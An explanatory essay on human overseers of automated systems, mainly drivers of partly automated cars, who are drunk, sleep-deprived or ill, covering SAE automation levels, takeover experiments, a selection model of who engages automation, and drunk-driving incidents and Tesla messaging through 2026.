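# Human overseers of AI systems who are drunk, tired or otherwise unfit to supervise

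## What a human overseer is expected to do

In 2018 a Tesla driver passed out on the Bay Bridge in San Francisco with a blood alcohol concentration more than twice the legal limit, which in California, as in most US states, is 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood. After waking, the driver told a highway patrol officer that this was not drunk driving, because the car was "on autopilot". Assembly member Pellerin recounts the incident in the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2502* (2026), an analysis of Pellerin's bill on drunk driving in partly automated cars. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but its safety depends on a driver who watches the road and corrects its mistakes, which an unconscious driver cannot do.

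Many automated systems do most of the work while a person, the overseer, watches them, judges their behaviour and steps in when they go wrong. The overseer may be a driver in a partly automated car, a physician who checks the output of diagnostic software, or an employee who approves the actions of an AI agent. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one natural person, typically someone with the authority to influence what the system does or what follows from it. The paper also points out the irony that developers often build such systems to do better than people, and then appoint people to catch the systems' errors. The drunk driver is an extreme case, since the drunkenness that may lead someone to switch the system on also makes them unable to supervise it.

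An overseer can fail at the job through impairment or inattention. Impairment is a temporary or lasting loss of the capacity to supervise, from alcohol, drugs, fatigue, illness or a similar cause. A drunk driver is impaired even when staring hard at the road. Inattention is a failure to attend to the task by someone who still has that capacity, such as a sober driver reading a text message.

### The steps of oversight

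An overseer has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and step in before the harm happens. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of engineers, divides the task of dealing with the road in much the same way, into detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, preparing a response, and carrying it out.

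In one of the standard's examples of these steps, a car is moving through stop-and-go traffic with an assistance system running when a faulty brake caliper makes it pull slightly to the left under braking. The driver has to feel the drift, understand that the car is leaving its lane and will continue to do so, choose between correcting the steering and switching the system off, and act while there is still room. A driver who feels the drift but blames it on the wind has still failed to supervise.

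The steps come one after another, so their times add up. Oversight works only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time available,

where the time available runs from the first sign of the fault to the last moment at which a correct action would still help. At 108 kilometres an hour a car covers 30 metres every second. Suppose, purely for illustration, that tiredness adds half a second to each of the four steps. The overseer then finishes two seconds later and 60 metres further down the road, although none of the four delays would look alarming alone.

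SAE International distinguishes monitoring a system's performance from supervising it. Monitoring means evaluating whether the system is doing its part properly, while supervising also includes responding as needed. Monitoring does not require constant watching, because a competent driver can adjust the radio and still check the road often enough. Seeing that a driver's eyes are open and facing the windscreen is therefore weak evidence that the driver is supervising.

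### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of an overseer's job to be reducing risk. From this they derive four conditions that a person must meet to do the job. In their view, an overseer is effective if and only if all four hold.

Causal power means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't give causal power, only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Epistemic access means "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation": what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would do. The knowledge can have gaps as long as it is enough for the task. Self-control means that the person "can decide for any path of action" the situation offers and "follow through with it". Fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard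 to the other interests at stake. Sterz and colleagues' example of a failure on this last condition is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides its output whenever it ranks people of colour highly, though such a person may fully meet the other three conditions.

Sterz and colleagues name severe sleep deprivation, being "under the influence of substances" and an active seizure as reasons why an overseer might lack self-control. They add that a person often needs self-control to have epistemic access or causal power at all, whereas self-control does not depend on either. For example, a driver learns of a dashboard warning only by paying attention to it long enough to take it in, and can brake only by pressing the pedal at the right moment. A driver who loses self-control can no longer use the warning or the pedal, even though both still work. Self-control does not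 have to fail first, however, and a seizure can take away all three at once.

In a table of factors that usually help or hinder oversight, they mark exhaustion as a hindrance to epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, but leave causal power unmarked. The mapping is a conceptual proposal, and they write that parts of it still need considerable empirical research. It does suggest how a designer could overlook exhaustion, much as an engineer can confirm that a car's pedals, steering and warning lights work without learning whether the driver is able to use them.

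Sterz and colleagues also include under self-control a case that looks more like inattention. They argue that oversight becomes ineffective if watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person cannot help drifting off. Grouping the bored watcher with the drunk one makes sense for reducing risk, since neither will catch the fault. But they need different remedies, because a chime can bring a bored person back to the task within moments but cannot make a drunk person sober.

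Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. On this account, a driver who is unconscious when the car starts to drift lacks self-control and so is not responsible for correcting the drift. Few people would accept that as the whole story, because earlier in the evening the driver could still choose whether to drink, get into the car and switch the system on. The definition allows the driver to be responsible for those choices, because it attaches responsibility to particular aspects of the world, and setting off is separate from steering back into lane. This seems right as an answer about blame, but it does not help the other people on the bridge, who need somebody capable in the seat when the fault occurs.

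Effectiveness also comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues call an overseer effective when that person is effective enough for the context. Fitness to supervise must likewise depend on context. An overseer is fit when they currently have enough capacity for the task at hand to notice a fault and respond correctly in time. Someone too tired to supervise a car on a motorway may still be able to review university applications that a colleague will check again tomorrow.

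### What Levels 2, 3 and 4 leave to the person

SAE International sorts driving features for road vehicles into six levels by how much of the driving stays with the human, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation wherever a person could drive). The levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so one car may offer a Level 2 feature on the highway and a Level 4 feature for parking. The disputed cases mostly fall in Levels 2 to 4. According to a one-page chart from SAE International (2021), at Level 2 the human in the driver's seat must supervise constantly, at Level 3 they must drive when the feature requests it, and at Level 4 they never have to take over.

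| Level | Who watches the road | Who responds when the system fails | The person in the driver's seat is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The person | The person, often with no warning | A driver |
| 3, conditional automation | The car | The person, after a request or an evident fault | A "fallback-ready user" |
| 4, high automation | The car | The car | A passenger |

The current edition of the standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), has new short descriptions of the levels that show the same division. The one for Level 2 now includes "continual driver supervision necessary", and the one for Level 4 includes "human driving not needed to mitigate risk".

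SAE calls Level 2 "partial driving automation". A plainer name is "supervised automation", because the car steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver carries out all four steps of oversight. The feature can recognise and respond to only some of what happens on the road, and it may give no warning when it meets something else, because it can't warn about an obstacle it hasn't detected. The driver must also judge when it is suitable to use the feature, and must be able to take over all of the driving immediately.

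At Level 3, the car does all the driving within set limits, and the person may stop watching the road. The person must still maintain what SAE International calls receptivity, "an aspect of consciousness" that means being able to turn one's attention reliably to a stimulus. The 2021 edition compares this to becoming aware of a fire alarm without having monitored it. The stimulus is usually a takeover request, the system's signal that the person must resume control (SAE's term is "request to intervene"). Some failures come without a request. If a front tyre bursts and the car lurches to the left, the person has to respond to the lurch itself, but the person isn't expected to notice if the glass falls out of a side mirror.

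At Level 3 the car does most of the noticing but leaves much of the rest to the person. After the signal, the person still has to grasp an unfamiliar traffic situation, choose between driving on and stopping somewhere safe, and do it promptly. A drunk person may hear the signal and still fail at all of this. The 2021 definition covers this case because it requires a fallback-ready user to be "properly qualified and able to operate the vehicle" as well as receptive. Level 3 therefore allows a good deal of inattention but no impairment that would spoil the takeover, while Level 2 allows neither inattention nor impairment.

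At Level 4, the user can be drunk or asleep while the automated driving feature is running. If the system reaches its limits or breaks down, it brings the car to a stable stop without help, and SAE International explicitly considers a user who is asleep when the freeway ends. The user is a passenger while the feature is on. In a car that people can also drive by hand, however, that passenger was the driver before switching the feature on, and if drunk, may become a drunk driver by asking for the controls back.

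### A role and a condition

People often defend an automated system by pointing out that a human is "in the loop", meaning that someone stands between the machine's decisions and their effects. The phrase can mean that a named person has the duty to watch the system and the authority to intervene, or that this person is currently able to do the job. A safety argument must establish both, but a staffing list can show only that someone has been assigned the role.

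The SAE standard shows how far a person's assigned role can differ from their fitness to perform it. Levels are assigned according to the manufacturer's design intention, and SAE International states that no complete set of tests could verify them. Likewise, a person's "role" is the one the design intends for them, whatever they are actually doing. In an example from the 2021 edition, a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep in the driver's seat is no longer receptive to a takeover request but is still the fallback-ready user. This is at odds with the definition of a fallback-ready user as someone who is receptive. The convention is sensible for sorting features into levels, because otherwise a feature's level would change whenever its user fell asleep. SAE International keeps the same meaning of "role" in the 2026 edition and warns that the document "is not a safety standard". It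 is a mistake to treat the label as evidence that somebody is ready to drive.

Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that meaningful human control of AI requires more than the authority to operate a system. People must also understand how the system reaches its decisions and have effective ways to intervene. A person's ability to do either can vary with their condition at the time. The EU's AI Act requires those who oversee high-risk systems to have competence, training and authority. A person keeps these from one shift to the next, but may not always be sober or rested.

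Some unfitness is predictable, and some of it is the reason people use the machine. An overseer's condition therefore matters more than it would if unfitness were rare and struck at random, like a first seizure in a healthy driver. In an invented example, a fit overseer misses 1 in 100 of the faults that need a human response, and an unfit one misses half. If 1 in 100 trips has an unfit overseer, the overall share of missed faults is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 1.5 per cent. If the same people instead turn on the same system mainly when they are drunk or worn out, so that 1 trip in 10 has an unfit overseer, the share rises to 5.9 per cent.

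When an overseer can be expected to be unfit, the overseer is not the only one responsible for deciding what to do. Oversight also depends on the machine and the rules, so manufacturers, employers and lawmakers share that responsibility. They could prevent the system from starting, test the person first, bring in another overseer, or allow only machines that need none. Each option has drawbacks. Preventing a car's automation from starting has an unusual one, because a drunk person may still be able to drive the car by hand.

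## What impairment does to the ability to supervise

### What counts as impairment

Calling impairment a loss of capacity means comparing what an overseer can do now with what the same person could do when sober, rested and well. A sober trainee who doesn't know what a warning light means may miss as many faults as a drunk expert, but the trainee isn't impaired, because they never had the skill. Overseers who have left the room are absent, which is also different from being impaired.

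Impairment differs from other problems with supervision in what would fix it. Training can supply a skill and a phone call can bring someone back to their post, but these will not sober anyone up, and neither will a chime. A drunk person has to wait for their body to clear the alcohol, a tired one has to sleep, and someone with dementia will not recover. An alarm does wake a sleeping person, but they stay groggy for some time afterwards. Impairment can also overlap with distraction, as when a drunk driver reads a text message.

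An impaired overseer can still be fit to supervise, because fitness also depends on the task. *Associating Vehicles Automation With Drivers Functional State Assessment Systems* illustrates this with a diagram comparing a driver's capacity with the capacity each level of automation requires. The risk of a crash stays low while the driver has more capacity than the task requires, but the situation can become critical if the task suddenly requires more. The diagram is schematic and has no measured threshold, but it shows how a mildly impaired person can be fit to supervise on an empty motorway and unfit a second later, when a lorry ahead sheds its load.

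### Alcohol

In *Effect of different alcohol levels on take-over performance in conditionally automated driving* (2018), Wiedemann, Naujoks and colleagues tested 36 drivers in a high-fidelity simulator. The drivers had either a placebo or enough alcohol to reach a blood alcohol concentration (BAC) of 0.05 or 0.08. The simulated car had conditional automation (Level 3), so the drivers could do a simple task until the car prompted them to take over. It gave the prompt by voice and with a picture of hands grabbing a steering wheel, in seven situations based on real traffic, such as a pedestrian crossing the road.

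At 0.08 the drivers took longer to re-engage and controlled both speed and lane position less well. At 0.05 they did somewhat worse on fewer measures, and those differences could have been due to chance. With only 36 people tested, this is weak evidence that 0.05 is safe.

The participants were also a favourable sample, since they had to be healthy, drink moderately and pass a screening for alcohol abuse, according to the trial's registration, MedPath's *Highly automated driving under alcohol*. Actual cases can involve far more alcohol. In October 2025 a man in Wuhan switched on his car's Level 2 system after drinking at dinner and fell asleep, and the car stopped at an intersection. Internet Info Agency's *Wuhan's First Drunk Driving Case Involving L2 Driver Assistance System* (2026) gives his BAC as 0.21, more than two and a half times the highest level in the experiment.

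There is much more research on drunk people driving by hand. *Investigating the Effects of Alcohol Consumption on Manual and Automated Driving* (Dong, Cha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 53 studies and sorted the effects into perception, cognition and action. Drivers who had drunk alcohol reacted later to signs, hazards and pedestrians, and looked at fewer points for longer. They misjudged their speed, braked late and then braked harder to compensate. Some studies found more steering errors at a BAC as low as 0.02. Alcohol therefore impairs every step of oversight, from noticing a fault to acting on it.

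Dong and colleagues count only two of the 53 studies as research on automated driving: the experiment by Wiedemann and colleagues and a study by Berthelon and Gineyt. The second measured lane keeping and braking at four alcohol levels, and "automated" in its title appears to refer to well-practised human skills rather than to a self-driving car. If so, the review's only direct evidence on drunk takeovers is the Wiedemann experiment.

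### Sleep loss

The best-known way to express the danger of fatigue is as an equivalent blood alcohol concentration (BAC). Dawson and Reid (1997), in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, concluded that moderate fatigue impairs people more than the alcohol level that the law forbids. In a study sponsored by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 39 transport workers and soldiers stayed awake for 28 hours and, separately, drank measured doses of alcohol up to a BAC of about 0.1. After 17 to 19 hours awake, or around midnight for someone who gets up at six in the morning, they did as badly on most tests as they did at a BAC of 0.05.

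The conversion from hours awake to blood alcohol level is rough. The same study put the equivalent of a blood alcohol level of 0.1 at 18 to 20 hours awake, only about an hour after the equivalent of 0.05. *Qualitative similarities in cognitive impairment associated with 24 h of sustained wakefulness* (Falleti, Maruff and colleagues, 2003) also criticised the earlier comparisons because people improve at tests with practice and because the studies measured change with an unsuitable statistic.

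Driving studies nevertheless support the main point. *Effects of stimulant drugs on actual and simulated driving* describes experiments in which a night without sleep increased drivers' weaving within the lane by 4.2 centimetres on average, about as much as a BAC of 0.08. Many of the on-road tests ended early because the drivers were too tired to continue.

*Asleep at the automated wheel* reports that sleep-deprived drivers took an average of 3.2 seconds to switch the automation off after a request to take over, against 2.4 seconds for drivers who had slept normally but had been on a long drive. The slowing was concentrated in about 30 per cent of the sleep-deprived drivers, so the average understates the risk they pose. That is only four or five people, since each group had 15, according to a report from UDV, the German insurers' accident research organisation. The comparison group was not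 fresh either, which may make the effect of sleep loss look smaller than it is.

### Grogginess on waking

People who have just woken up go through sleep inertia, a period of slow thinking and sleepiness. In *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021) let 31 drivers fall asleep in a simulator, confirmed with scalp electrodes that they were asleep, and then woke them to drive. Fifteen seconds after waking, the drivers made more errors than when alert. They kept their lane very badly for the first three minutes and held their speed less steadily for at least ten.

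*Resync (2021)* summarises an earlier study from the same group, which found that 60 seconds should be enough for drivers to take over after sleep, although they reacted about three seconds more slowly. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 90 metres in three seconds.

A NASA rule of thumb for aviation limits naps to 40 minutes so that pilots don't enter deep sleep. *Strategic naps in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) concludes that this rule does not suit driving. In the study, 24 drivers were woken after 20, 40 or 60 minutes and then drove through a town. They took over more slowly after longer naps but did not make more errors. Errors increased with the proportion of deep sleep. The drivers had been told to sleep no more than four hours the night before, which probably helped them reach deep sleep quickly. People who nap in a car because they are exhausted will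 often be short of sleep too.

*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) reports that drivers who woke from deeper sleep stages still had the slow brain waves typical of sleep, even though their hearts beat faster, perhaps from stress. These drivers also made more errors, but they were not significantly slower to press the button that gave them control. Pressing the button quickly is therefore poor evidence that a driver has understood the road ahead.

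Full recovery from sleep inertia takes longer than a takeover. *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia*, from August 2026, reports that performance levels off about 35 minutes after waking. Aviation guidelines advise pilots to wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. Tomzig and colleagues cite a 2011 Air Canada flight on which the first officer returned to duty less than a minute after waking. Seven passengers were injured, and investigators identified sleep inertia as the main cause.

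### Other drugs and illness

Impairment from other drugs can't be measured on the alcohol scale. *Sensitivity and Validity of Psychometric Tests for Assessing Driving Impairment* warns that sleep loss, alcohol and sedatives have different kinds of effects, and that sedatives may have more specific effects on simple laboratory tests. A test that detects tiredness in an overseer could therefore miss sedation, or the reverse.

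The effects of illness vary even more. Mild dementia, unlike a seizure, may leave a person able to hear a warning and turn the wheel but slow to work out what is happening. Researchers in Toronto studied this group in *Dynamics of Affective States During Takeover Requests in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025). Their participants with cognitive impairment were at least 65 and either held a valid driving licence or had given up driving within the past 18 months. A person with a lasting impairment can therefore still be legally allowed to drive.

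*Highly automated driving*, from December 2025, suggests why such an impairment would matter. Working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds, was the main predictor of whether drivers avoided a collision when taking over from the car. But drivers who were better at holding back a response had a higher risk of collision.

### Is watching easier than driving?

A person who is too drunk to drive may also be too drunk to supervise a car that drives itself. The overseer has less to do than a driver for most of a trip, but the car hands over control or fails at the difficult moments, so the hardest thing the overseer may have to do is no easier than it would be for a driver. Watching the car is also demanding in ways that driving is not.

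Supervision requires vigilance, which means staying ready for a rare event over a long period. The evidence on how alcohol affects vigilance is mixed. *Alcohol and vigilance performance* (Koelega, 1995) reviewed 38 comparisons of alcohol with placebo. Some vigilance tasks suffered at a BAC of 0.03, while others showed no effect at 0.10. In *Effects of a moderate evening alcohol dose. II*, alcohol made people weave more in a driving simulator but did not affect a simple reaction test. These results are the best support for the inference that an overseer who has been drinking can still supervise, as long as nothing complicated happens.

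In *Sensitivity and Validity of Psychometric Tests for Assessing Driving Impairment*, a sleepless night harmed vigilance and divided attention at least as much as it harmed lane keeping on a highway. Supervising can also reveal tiredness that doesn't show during driving. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* found that people on their usual sleep schedules reacted more slowly and had more lapses of attention when supervising a self-driving car than when driving by hand.

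An overseer who has to step in must also work out what the traffic is doing within seconds. *Low blood alcohol concentrations and driver behaviour*, a review of 1,126 findings, concludes that above 0.05 people cope badly with rapidly changing traffic, unforeseen events and several demands at once. A takeover can involve all of these. Dong and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had trained on a driving task while drunk performed it like sober drivers. Practice may therefore protect some skills, but few people have practised emergency takeovers.

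Overseers have to judge their own condition, often with nobody else there to do it. Pirooz, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Development of the DADSS Breath Alcohol Sensor System for Automobiles*, gave volunteers alcohol in a laboratory and asked how safe they would feel driving. Most did not feel safe at the legal limit of 0.08, but nearly 30 per cent did. This figure is rough because the self-ratings plotted in the paper come from 17 people. Dong and colleagues report that people rate their driving lower as they drink more, yet underestimate how drunk they are, and that binge drinkers feel more confident than others at the same dose.

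*The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements* (Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues, 2025) found that sleep loss made people slightly worse at judging their own performance, but that rested people were not good at it either. In the study, 182 people were assigned to a night without sleep or to normal sleep, and rated their performance after each of five kinds of test. The sleepless group had a 55 per cent chance of correctly placing themselves above or below the median, compared with 59 per cent for the rested group and 50 per cent for guessing. The common belief that tired people cannot tell how tired they are therefore needs revising. The poor self-judgement in both groups is also a problem for any rule that relies on overseers to declare themselves unfit.

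### From the simulator to the road

Of the 53 studies that Dong and colleagues reviewed, 52 took place in simulators and the other used a closed stretch of road. Researchers cannot safely put drunk people in traffic to test whether they notice a fault. The on-road results for sleep loss give some confidence that the effects run in the same direction on real roads, but the exact times are harder to apply there.

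Most takeover experiments measure response time from an alarm. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that drivers using Level 2 systems on real roads often take over without one, so there is no request from which to time them. Experiments with an alarm show how quickly a drunk person responds once told of a problem, but not whether that person would have noticed it unaided, as Level 2 requires.

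Tests in real cars have a different limitation. The participants in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* were young, experienced and highly attentive, and the paper advises treating their takeover times as relatively short reference values. A system that gives every driver only that much time may not give enough to those who are less alert or experienced.

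### Hard cases

The legal limit is a threshold for enforcement (0.05 in Utah, for example), and a driver just under it may still be impaired. Alcohol also keeps entering the blood after the last drink. In the experiment by Pirooz and colleagues, people who drank a large dose within ten minutes felt its effects most strongly about 50 minutes later, so someone who is under the limit when the trip begins may be over it when they have to take over from the car.

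Tiredness makes a person's blood alcohol concentration (BAC) even less informative. *Alcohol-Induced Sleepiness and Memory Function* describes people who spent only five hours a night in bed for five days. A low dose of alcohol made them as sleepy as people who had spent eight hours in bed and drunk twice as much. Even a reading of zero does not guarantee fitness. *Sleep, Sleepiness, and Alcohol Use* describes a study in which young pilots drank in the evening until their BAC reached 0.10 to 0.12. More than 14 hours later, when the alcohol had left their blood, they still flew a simulator worse than they did after a placebo.

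A worker who has slept too little for years is impaired compared with the same person after proper rest, but would never count as impaired if the comparison were with their performance last month. Losing even one to three hours of sleep in a night can reduce alertness the next day, and the effects accumulate. Habitually sleep-deprived workers may notice that they are sleepy, as participants did in the field study *Sleepiness and Fatigue as Consequences of Cumulative Sleep Restriction*, without noticing their mistakes. Sundelin and colleagues cite an experiment in which three nights of short sleep made people less aware of their errors, although one night of no sleep did not.

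The evidence is thinnest for people on prescribed sedatives. Wiedemann and colleagues excluded anyone taking drugs other than oral contraceptives, so their results don't show how alcohol and medication combine in a takeover. A prescription shows that a doctor thought the treatment worthwhile, but it doesn't establish whether the patient can supervise a car. A patient whose illness keeps them awake at night might supervise better with the drug than without it. The drug's effect on supervision depends on the dose, the time of day and the task.

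## Why people hand over control when they are least able to supervise

In the experiments on drunk and sleepy drivers, researchers decided who drank and who stayed awake. On real roads, people choose when to use automation, and they may be most inclined to use it when they are too drunk or tired to supervise it. Handing over the driving can also make people sleepy, because watching gives them so little to do. In some systems, such as insulin pumps, a malfunction can impair the thinking of the person who is meant to catch it.

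### When impairment leads to delegation

Someone who leaves a bar knowing they are drunk has a reason to switch the system on that a sober driver lacks. The worse they expect to drive, the better the car seems by comparison. Electrek's *Tesla driver passes out drunk on Autopilot* mentions a Tesla owner who boasted on video in 2025 of driving drunk with Full Self-Driving (FSD) and argued that the car was a safer driver than he was. FSD is more capable than Autopilot because it obeys traffic signals and changes lanes, but it is still a Level 2 system that needs constant supervision.

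The owner's comparison leaves out the supervisor, who was the drunk owner himself. He could be right that the car steers better than he does and still be wrong that the two together are safe enough. (Whether they are at least safer than a drunk person driving by hand is a separate question.)

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that human oversight "does not arise incidentally" and that organisations must designate people for the role and train them. In a private car, the driver takes on the role by switching the system on, at any hour and in any condition, and nobody vets them first.

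People who hand over control because they are unfit must first recognise that they are unfit. Some of Pirooz and colleagues' volunteers felt safe to drive at the legal alcohol limit, and people like them have no special reason to hand over. Illness is often easier to recognise. In April 2024 a man having a heart attack let Tesla's FSD drive him 13 miles to an emergency room, and Tesla reposted his story. Gregory Magno of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, emailed Tesla about the post, and the agency later attached the email to *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024).

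### How selection changes who is supervising

Let p be the share of all trips on which the driver is impaired. Let a be the share of those impaired trips on which the driver engages the system, and b the same share for sober trips. The impaired share of automated trips is then

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

The numerator counts automated trips with an impaired driver, and the denominator counts all automated trips.

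Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of trips have an impaired driver, and that impaired drivers engage the system on 90 per cent of their trips and sober drivers on 20 per cent of theirs. Out of 1,000 trips, impaired drivers would use the system on 18 of their 20 and sober drivers on 196 of their 980. Impaired drivers would therefore supervise 18 of the 214 automated trips, or about 8.4 per cent, although they make only 2 per cent of all trips.

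Suppose that sober supervisors miss 5 per cent of faults and impaired ones miss 60 per cent. If both groups used the system equally often, supervisors would miss 6.1 per cent of faults overall. With the difference in use described above, they miss 9.6 per cent. Impaired supervisors oversee only one automated trip in twelve but account for about half of the missed faults.

For a given p, the impaired share depends only on the ratio of a to b, which is 4.5 here. If sober drivers came to use the system as often as drunk ones, that share would fall back to 2 per cent. There would still be 18 drunk trips using the system in every 1,000 trips, and none of them would be any safer. The average safety record of an automated system can therefore improve just because more sober people start using it.

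The formula also treats p as fixed, but automation may change it. Some people who would have taken a taxi or stayed the night may take the car instead because it can do most of the driving. If automation adds five such trips to the 1,000, all drunk and automated, the impaired share rises to 23 in 219, or 10.5 per cent. The calculation of missed faults also assumes that faults are equally common on drunk and sober trips, which is doubtful because drunk drivers are likely to be going home at night.

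### Incidents from 2018 to November 2026

The man arrested on the Bay Bridge in 2018 was an early example. Electrek also describes a drunk driver who slept for about seven miles on Autopilot that year before the highway patrol could stop the car. In May 2019, Dutch police stopped a Tesla driver who was allegedly asleep and under the influence of alcohol, according to Business Insider. In Norway in 2021, a Tesla stopped by itself after its drunk driver lost consciousness.

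Several cases followed in 2026. Late one morning in March, a motorist in Vacaville, California, reported a driver slumped at the wheel of a Tesla moving through busy streets. Police stopped the car and arrested the driver on suspicion of being under the influence of alcohol and marijuana. In August, a man whom Arizona police had jailed for drunk driving blamed "self-driving" technology for taking him through a motorway work zone at 80 miles an hour, as Weiss (2026) reported in *Tesla driver blames 'self-driving' tech for 80-mph work-zone DUI*. In November, a Tesla in self-driving mode hit two illuminated arrow boards at a work zone on Interstate 70 in Indiana. The driver's blood alcohol concentration was 0.14, according to Construction Equipment's *Drunk Driver Puts Tesla in Self-Driving Mode, Hits Arrow Boards* (2026).

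Sober drivers have fallen asleep too. In October 2026, a Tesla sped past flares and cones near Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that the 22-year-old driver was not drunk and told officers he had been asleep while using Full Self-Driving. The next month, police in Ottawa fined another sleeping Tesla driver 490 Canadian dollars (Fadilpasic, 2026, *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*). By then, NBC News had found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026 (Shepardson, 2026, *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*). The problem extends beyond Tesla, since the car in a fatal 2024 crash in Philadelphia was a Ford.

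In Arizona, Fairfield and Indiana, the cars had entered places where crews had closed lanes or changed the road layout. A Level 2 car may well need its driver's help there, but three cases are too few to show that such places are especially dangerous for unfit supervisors.

### What the incidents cannot measure

We can't estimate from these anecdotes how often this happens. A drunk driver whose car crashes, or who passes out in view of other motorists, may end up in the news, but one whose car gets home without trouble usually leaves no public record. The videos have a similar bias. A clip of someone asleep also doesn't show whether they were exhausted when they switched the system on or became sleepy while supervising it.

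It can also be unclear whether the automation was on, and a driver facing charges has a motive to blame the car. Accounts differ on whether FSD was active in the Fairfield case, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Driver Said He Was Asleep Before I-80 Crash Injured Two Officers*.

To estimate a and b, researchers would need to know the driver's condition on a sample of ordinary trips, with and without automation. For alcohol, they could get this information by breath-testing randomly chosen drivers at the roadside and matching the results to their cars' logs. No public data set appears to provide it.

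Regulators have asked for some of the data needed to answer this question. In a 2024 request about crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven each month in each driving mode. Those figures would show how much people use the system but not who is drunk. For each crash, the agency asked for the time, place, speed and software version, but did not ask separately whether the driver was sober. In a letter, Senator Markey's office complained of gaps in NHTSA's data and of "misleading and incomplete safety statistics" from Tesla.

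Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois asked NHTSA in September 2026 how many crashes since the start of 2024 had involved drowsy, inattentive or disengaged drivers using Autopilot or FSD. His office included the question in a press release, *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026). Even a complete count of these crashes would not show how often tired people use the systems without crashing, or how often they crash when driving by hand.

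### Design and marketing

Drivers decide when to engage a system, but manufacturers influence the decision. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot, it criticised a "mismatch of weak usage controls and high control authority", meaning that the system did much of the driving but its safeguards against misuse were too weak. In a December 2023 recall report covering about 2 million cars, Tesla acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

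In April 2024, Tesla briefed NHTSA and stressed that its manual, its in-car display and a YouTube video all told drivers to stay vigilant. Magno replied in a May email that Tesla's posts on X conflicted with this message and might encourage viewers to think of FSD as a chauffeur. One post stated that FSD "can help reduce fatigue since you won't have to frequently make micro-adjustments". Another promoted a user's story about how FSD could help ageing drivers keep driving when they were losing confidence. If FSD does keep these drivers on the road, it also raises p, because some of them would otherwise have stopped driving.

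The post that came closest to mentioning alcohol was a video of a 50-minute drive home from a sporting event. Tesla reposted the video with a monthly price of $99. A member of the public had commented on the original that they "can foresee more drinkers getting home safely". Reposting the video does not mean Tesla endorsed the comment, but the comment shows that at least one viewer thought the system was suitable for people who had been drinking.

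Tesla's website also gave conflicting messages. Its store page had a disclaimer that the features "require active driver supervision", but its Autopilot page had a video that opened with the statement "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." Magno asked Tesla to make its public messages match its instructions.

Electrek blames the arrests on a decade of such marketing. That is plausible, but the arrests alone can't establish it, because a drunk person with no other way home might well have switched on a system with a less impressive name.

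### Prompts for drowsy drivers

In September 2025 Tesla went further than general advertising. MobileSyrup's *New Tesla notification suggests drowsy drivers use Full Self-Driving* (2025) describes two messages that appeared in the cars after a software update: "Lane drift detected. Let FSD assist so you can stay focused." and "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD."

The reports are fairly credible. They come mainly from *WIRED*, which had learned of the lane-drift message from a hacker who follows Tesla's software. InsideEVs describes a purported screenshot of the message from a user, with the added instruction "Pull down to activate FSD (Supervised)". Tanya Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Tesla to warn that the new function could promote the use of FSD "by a driver who is drowsy or otherwise impaired". She wrote that the function recommended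 FSD when the driver might not be capable of continuous supervision.

Tesla's manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive. Topka asked Tesla whether it still stood by them and how it reconciled them with the new function. Tesla does not seem to have answered in public. According to Shepardson, Tesla says both Autopilot and FSD require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. A cabin camera also checks whether the driver is watching the road, and a driver who ignores repeated alerts can lose access to FSD.

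On a charitable reading, the messages are meant to help someone who will keep driving anyway. A drifting car is dangerous, and the system may hold its lane better than the driver does. Krishnamoorthi accepts part of this. He distinguishes an alert driver who drifts for a moment from one the car has identified as drowsy, and argues that encouraging the drowsy driver to use FSD "presents a fundamentally different safety question". The car can also be wrong about a drift. One owner said the message appeared when only the road surface had changed.

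In the selection formula, an ordinary advertisement may raise both a and b, since sober and impaired people both see it. A message that appears only when the car detects drowsiness raises a but barely changes b. In the invented example, suppose that drowsy drivers had used the system on 20 per cent of trips, like everyone else, until the prompts persuaded them to use it on 90 per cent. The impaired share of automated trips would rise from 2 to 8.4 per cent. A message directing the driver to the nearest rest area would not have this effect.

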